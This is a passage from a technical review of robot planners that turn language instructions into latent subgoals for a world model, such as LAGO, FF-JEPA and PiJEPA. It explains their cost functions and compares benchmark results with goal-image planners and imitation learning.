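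The cross-entropy method then searches for actions whose predicted states $\hat z_1, \dots, \hat z_H$ pass close to the subgoals $z_1^{sg}, \dots, z_K^{sg}$. The cost is

$$J = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda^k \left(-\tau \log \sum_{h=1}^{H} e^{-\text{MSE}(\hat z_h,\, z_k^{sg})/\tau}\right),$$

where MSE is the mean squared error. The weight $\lambda$ can make later subgoals count for less, but it was 1 in most of the tests. The part in brackets is a soft minimum, which at a low temperature $\tau$ almost equals the smallest error along the predicted path.

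Suppose a plan has one subgoal and three steps, with errors of 0.5, 0.02 and 0.3. At the paper's temperature of 0.001, the second step dominates the sum and the cost is about 0.02. A plain mean would be 0.27, even though the plan almost reached the subgoal. At a temperature of 1, the three terms in the sum would be 0.61, 0.98 and 0.74, so every step would affect the cost.

The difference matters more with several subgoals, because a plan can't be close to all of them at every step. For example, a robot might be at position 0 on a line, with subgoals at 2 and 4 and squared distance as the error.

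| Positions over four steps | Sum of the two mean errors | Sum of the two smallest errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3, 3 | 4.5 | 1 |

With means, the planner would stop at 3 to stay near both subgoals, but with minimums it goes on to 4. LAGO's ablations are consistent with this. In a grid world called Kingdom, replacing the soft minimum with a plain sum lowered success from 70% to zero, and so did raising the temperature to 0.3. The reported error margins suggest only about ten trials per setting, but a drop that large is hard to attribute to chance.

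A drawback of the minimum is that it depends only on the plan's best moment for each subgoal, so touching the sponge between two subgoals doesn't raise the cost. The cost also doesn't depend on the order in which the plan reaches the subgoals.

### Tests against goal images and imitation

The LAGO team trained its model on 50,000 recorded transitions with actions and 10,000 expert demonstrations with instructions but no actions. The baseline planners learned from the same transitions but not the demonstrations. They received a goal image and, like LAGO, planned ten steps ahead. The team also trained a behavioural-cloning policy with the same encoders and number of parameters as LAGO.

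The experiments varied the distance to the goal in three environments. In the first, a dot had to move between two rooms through a narrow door. In the second, Kingdom, a knight followed instructions such as "reach the left of the dragon" on a map that changed every time, and stepping into water ended the attempt. In the third, a simulated arm moved a cube. The table gives success rates, with distances in steps for the first two environments and in the simulator's units for the cube.

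| Test | Best planner with a goal image | Behavioural cloning | LAGO | LAGO with true subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms, 200 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Kingdom, 6 | 78% | 56% | 97% | 100% |
| Kingdom, 10 | 15% | 30% | 84% | 98% |
| Kingdom, 18 | 0% | 1% | 8% | 39% |
| Cube, 0.08 | 86% | 70% | 85% | 94% |
| Cube, 0.2 | 9% | 45% | 55% | 46% |
| Cube, 0.3 | 6% | 45% | 29% | 32% |
| Cube, 0.4 | 0% | 40% | 11% | 20% |

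The best evidence for planning from an instruction comes from Kingdom, where LAGO did far better than cloning at medium distances. Both methods succeeded every time in the two-room test, so it doesn't show which is better. Cloning did better at the two longest cube distances, 0.3 and 0.4. The error margins suggest about 20 trials per distance, so cloning's lead at 0.3 could be chance, but its lead at 0.4 probably isn't. The planners also had help with the cube from a rule that automatically closed the gripper when it came near the cube.

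In the last column, the true intermediate states replace LAGO's predicted subgoals. With the cube at 0.4, this raised success only to 20%, half the rate of cloning, so most of the failures at that distance must come from the world model, the cost or the search rather than from translating the instruction. In Kingdom at 18 steps, true subgoals raised success from 8% to 39%, so the predicted subgoals were a large part of the problem there.

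LAGO's lead over goal images comes mainly from having subgoals. When the team gave DINO-WM true subgoals, its success in Kingdom at 10 steps rose from 10% to 88%, slightly above LAGO's 84%. LAGO never succeeded at that distance when it predicted only the final state, but it reached 18% with two subgoals and 78% with five. Translating a sentence into one goal state would not have been enough, which fits the earlier results on hierarchical planning from images.

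An earlier version of *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* compared the two kinds of goal by having LAGO predict subgoals from a goal image instead of an instruction. The instruction worked slightly better in the two-room and cube environments and slightly worse in Kingdom. The paper attributes the instruction's advantage to the richer meaning in language features. A simpler explanation is that the instructions in those two environments gave coordinates, as in "move the cube to position [x, y]", which people rarely do when they talk. Such an instruction is as exact as a photograph but leaves out the pose of the arm, so it avoids both under-specification and over-specification.

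### Comparison with vision-language rewards

The team also kept the planner and used existing vision-language models to score how well imagined states matched the instruction. One, PE-Core, is a general model trained on images and text. Another, LIV, was trained on robot data, and the team fine-tuned one copy of it on LAGO's demonstrations. The second environment, Scene, has a drawer, a window and a cube in a mostly fixed layout.

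| Source of the planning cost | Kingdom, 6 steps | Scene |
|---|---|---|
| PE-Core | 6.0% | 0% |
| LIV | 8.8% | 12.5% |
| LIV, fine-tuned | 52.6% | 48.8% |
| LAGO | 97.0% | 55.3% |

The comparison with fine-tuned LIV is the fairest, because both systems were trained on the same demonstrations. LAGO's advantage is large in Kingdom but within the margin of error in Scene.

A larger reward model, Robo-Dopamine, was too slow to plan with because it takes 451 milliseconds per image. LAGO's planner evaluates 3,000 candidates for each action, so even scoring only their final states, one at a time, would take more than 22 minutes. LAGO predicts its five subgoals once per planning step, in about 11 milliseconds, and then compares the candidates with them using simple arithmetic.

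Predicting the goal's latent state requires a lot of labelled data. Even at ten frames each, 10,000 demonstrations contain twice as many frames as there are transitions in LAGO's action data. A simulator can produce the captions from a template, but on a real robot people would have to write them. GWM, which uses the scoring approach, needs no language labels to train its world model. The scoring approach has also been tested outside simulation, while LAGO has not yet been. GWM ran on a real arm, and *ForeSay* (2026), which translates V-JEPA 2-AC's predictions into a space shared with sentences, reached 84.1% safe placement in live trials.

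### New wording

LAGO's main tests used the same sentence templates as its training. A later experiment tested it on 289 paraphrases of 18 LIBERO instructions. One paraphrase of "put the moka pot on the stove" was "lift the espresso pot and rest it on the burner". LAGO predicted the final state from each paraphrase, and the team checked whether the prediction was closest to the right one of about nine real states from the same scene. Guessing would succeed about 12% of the time.

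LAGO chose correctly for 79.2% of the paraphrases overall and 56.9% of those furthest from the original. Adding 310,000 captioned video clips from other robot datasets, without their actions, raised these figures to 89.7% and 76.1% at the same model size, and a model about four times as large reached 94.6% and 87.4%. Captioned video can therefore improve how the model handles reworded instructions without more action data. But the tasks were familiar, and the test did not involve using a planner to reach the predicted states.

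Strohm and colleagues did plan with new wording, using a simpler design on their simulated table of small objects. They kept the world model frozen and trained a small separate network to predict one goal state from a sentence and the current image. When the task was only to move the disc to a coloured zone, planning with the predicted state succeeded in 84% of trials, compared with 100% for a goal image. They also swapped the named zone with one of another colour, which put the wrong zone where targets usually are. The disc ended closer to the named zone in all 300 trials, so the network was using the colour word.

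Pushing an object was much harder. A single sentence led to success in 6% of straight pushes and 4% of steered ones, compared with 30% and 17% for a goal image. Splitting the request into three sentences, for getting behind the object, pushing it halfway and finishing, raised success to 25% for both kinds of push, about as good as a goal image. LAGO learns such stages from its demonstrations, whereas here the user has to spell them out. With nouns that were not in the network's training data, success fell to 9% and 6%.

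### When several outcomes fit the sentence

Strohm and colleagues attribute the remaining gap on single sentences to a mismatch: a sentence describes a set of states, but their network must output one. A similar network that received the goal image instead of the sentence did almost exactly as well as the ordinary image planner, so the training method didn't cause the gap.

Squared error makes this problem worse because a network trained with it learns to predict the average of all outcomes that fit its input. *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* points out that this average may not match any scene the robot could see. Suppose half the demonstrations of "put the mug on a shelf" use a shelf at 20 cm and half use one at 40 cm. If height were the only feature, the network would predict 30 cm, and the planner would get its lowest cost by holding the mug in the air between the shelves.

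LAGO's subgoal loss can lead the network to average the possible goals when an instruction is ambiguous, although the current image often narrows the possibilities. If the gripper is already rising past the lower shelf, the upper one is more likely. At the start of the task, however, the image can't show which shelf the user prefers. A generative network could pick one shelf at random instead of averaging, which would give the planner a reachable goal but not necessarily the right one.

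### A separate subgoal planner

*FF-JEPA* tried both kinds of network for its separate subgoal predictor. The first version had no language input and learned one task at a time. The December 2026 version adds instructions, which mainly indicate which of the training tasks to do.

LAGO places its subgoals at fractions of the remaining task, so on a 200-step route the first is 40 steps away. FF-JEPA's subgoals are a fixed number of steps apart, and its planner searches only for a way to reach the nearest one, which keeps each search short. The table shows success rates on LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten simulated arm tasks, and in Basement, where a simulated four-legged robot must find one of 20 landmarks. Diffusion Policy is an imitation method trained on the same demonstrations, including their actions.

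| System | Goal | LIBERO-Goal | Basement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | Instruction | 94.5% | 65.2% |
| World model, one level | Goal image | 4.3% | 5.3% |
| HWM | Goal image | 5.3% | 29.3% |
| FF-JEPA, one fixed prediction | Instruction | 89.0% | 82.0% |
| FF-JEPA, random samples | Instruction | 82.5% | 90.7% |

The goal-image planners started from different positions in LIBERO-Goal, but that can't explain such a large gap. They also had no demonstrations of the tasks. In the closer comparison, with Diffusion Policy, FF-JEPA did slightly worse with the arm and clearly better in the building.

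Random sampling unexpectedly helped the robot in Basement when it got stuck against a wall. The fixed predictor kept producing the same subgoal, while the sampling predictor eventually produced one that led the robot out. Averaging did little harm in these tests, probably because the demonstrations of each task were so similar. An instruction like the one about the shelves would be a harder test.

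The choice of world model mattered far more. On LIBERO-Goal, FF-JEPA succeeded in 89.0% of trials with features trained by inverse dynamics and in 6.8% with features trained by SIGReg. The SIGReg features held almost no information about the objects beyond what the arm's position already provided, so a subgoal in that space can't specify where the mug should go, however well the predictor handles the instruction.

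The FF-JEPA team tested only in simulation, with two training runs per result, and did not try unseen tasks. FF-JEPA and LAGO both learn their subgoals from experts, regardless of whether their own planners can reach them. *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (2026) criticises this and trains the upper level on what the planner below it achieves.

### Language in the search but not in the cost

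PiJEPA, a navigation system from *Policy-Guided World Model Planning for Language-Conditioned Visual Navigation* (March 2026), uses the instruction only to start its search, and its cost function still uses a goal image. Its policy, a version of Octo, proposes four short routes, and their average and spread set the starting point for a search much like the cross-entropy method.

The evaluation compared planned routes with recorded ones, without running a robot. With V-JEPA 2 features, PiJEPA's routes ended an average of 2.88 m from the recorded end points, compared with 3.02 m for the policy alone and 3.29 m for a search that ignored the instruction. Picking the best of the policy's four proposals gave 2.87 m, so the further search did not improve the end point.

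In one failure, the instruction was "Follow the building," but several buildings were in view. The policy steered the robot toward the wrong one. The world model predicted nearly the same future whatever the robot did, so the planner could do little to correct the mistake.

A policy that starts the search can also be combined with subgoals that come from the instruction. *PILOT* (Liu, Cui and Desingh, 2026) did this on a real robot arm, using a video model to generate the subgoals. It succeeded in 68.8% of trials over four tasks, compared with 55.0% when the search started without the policy.
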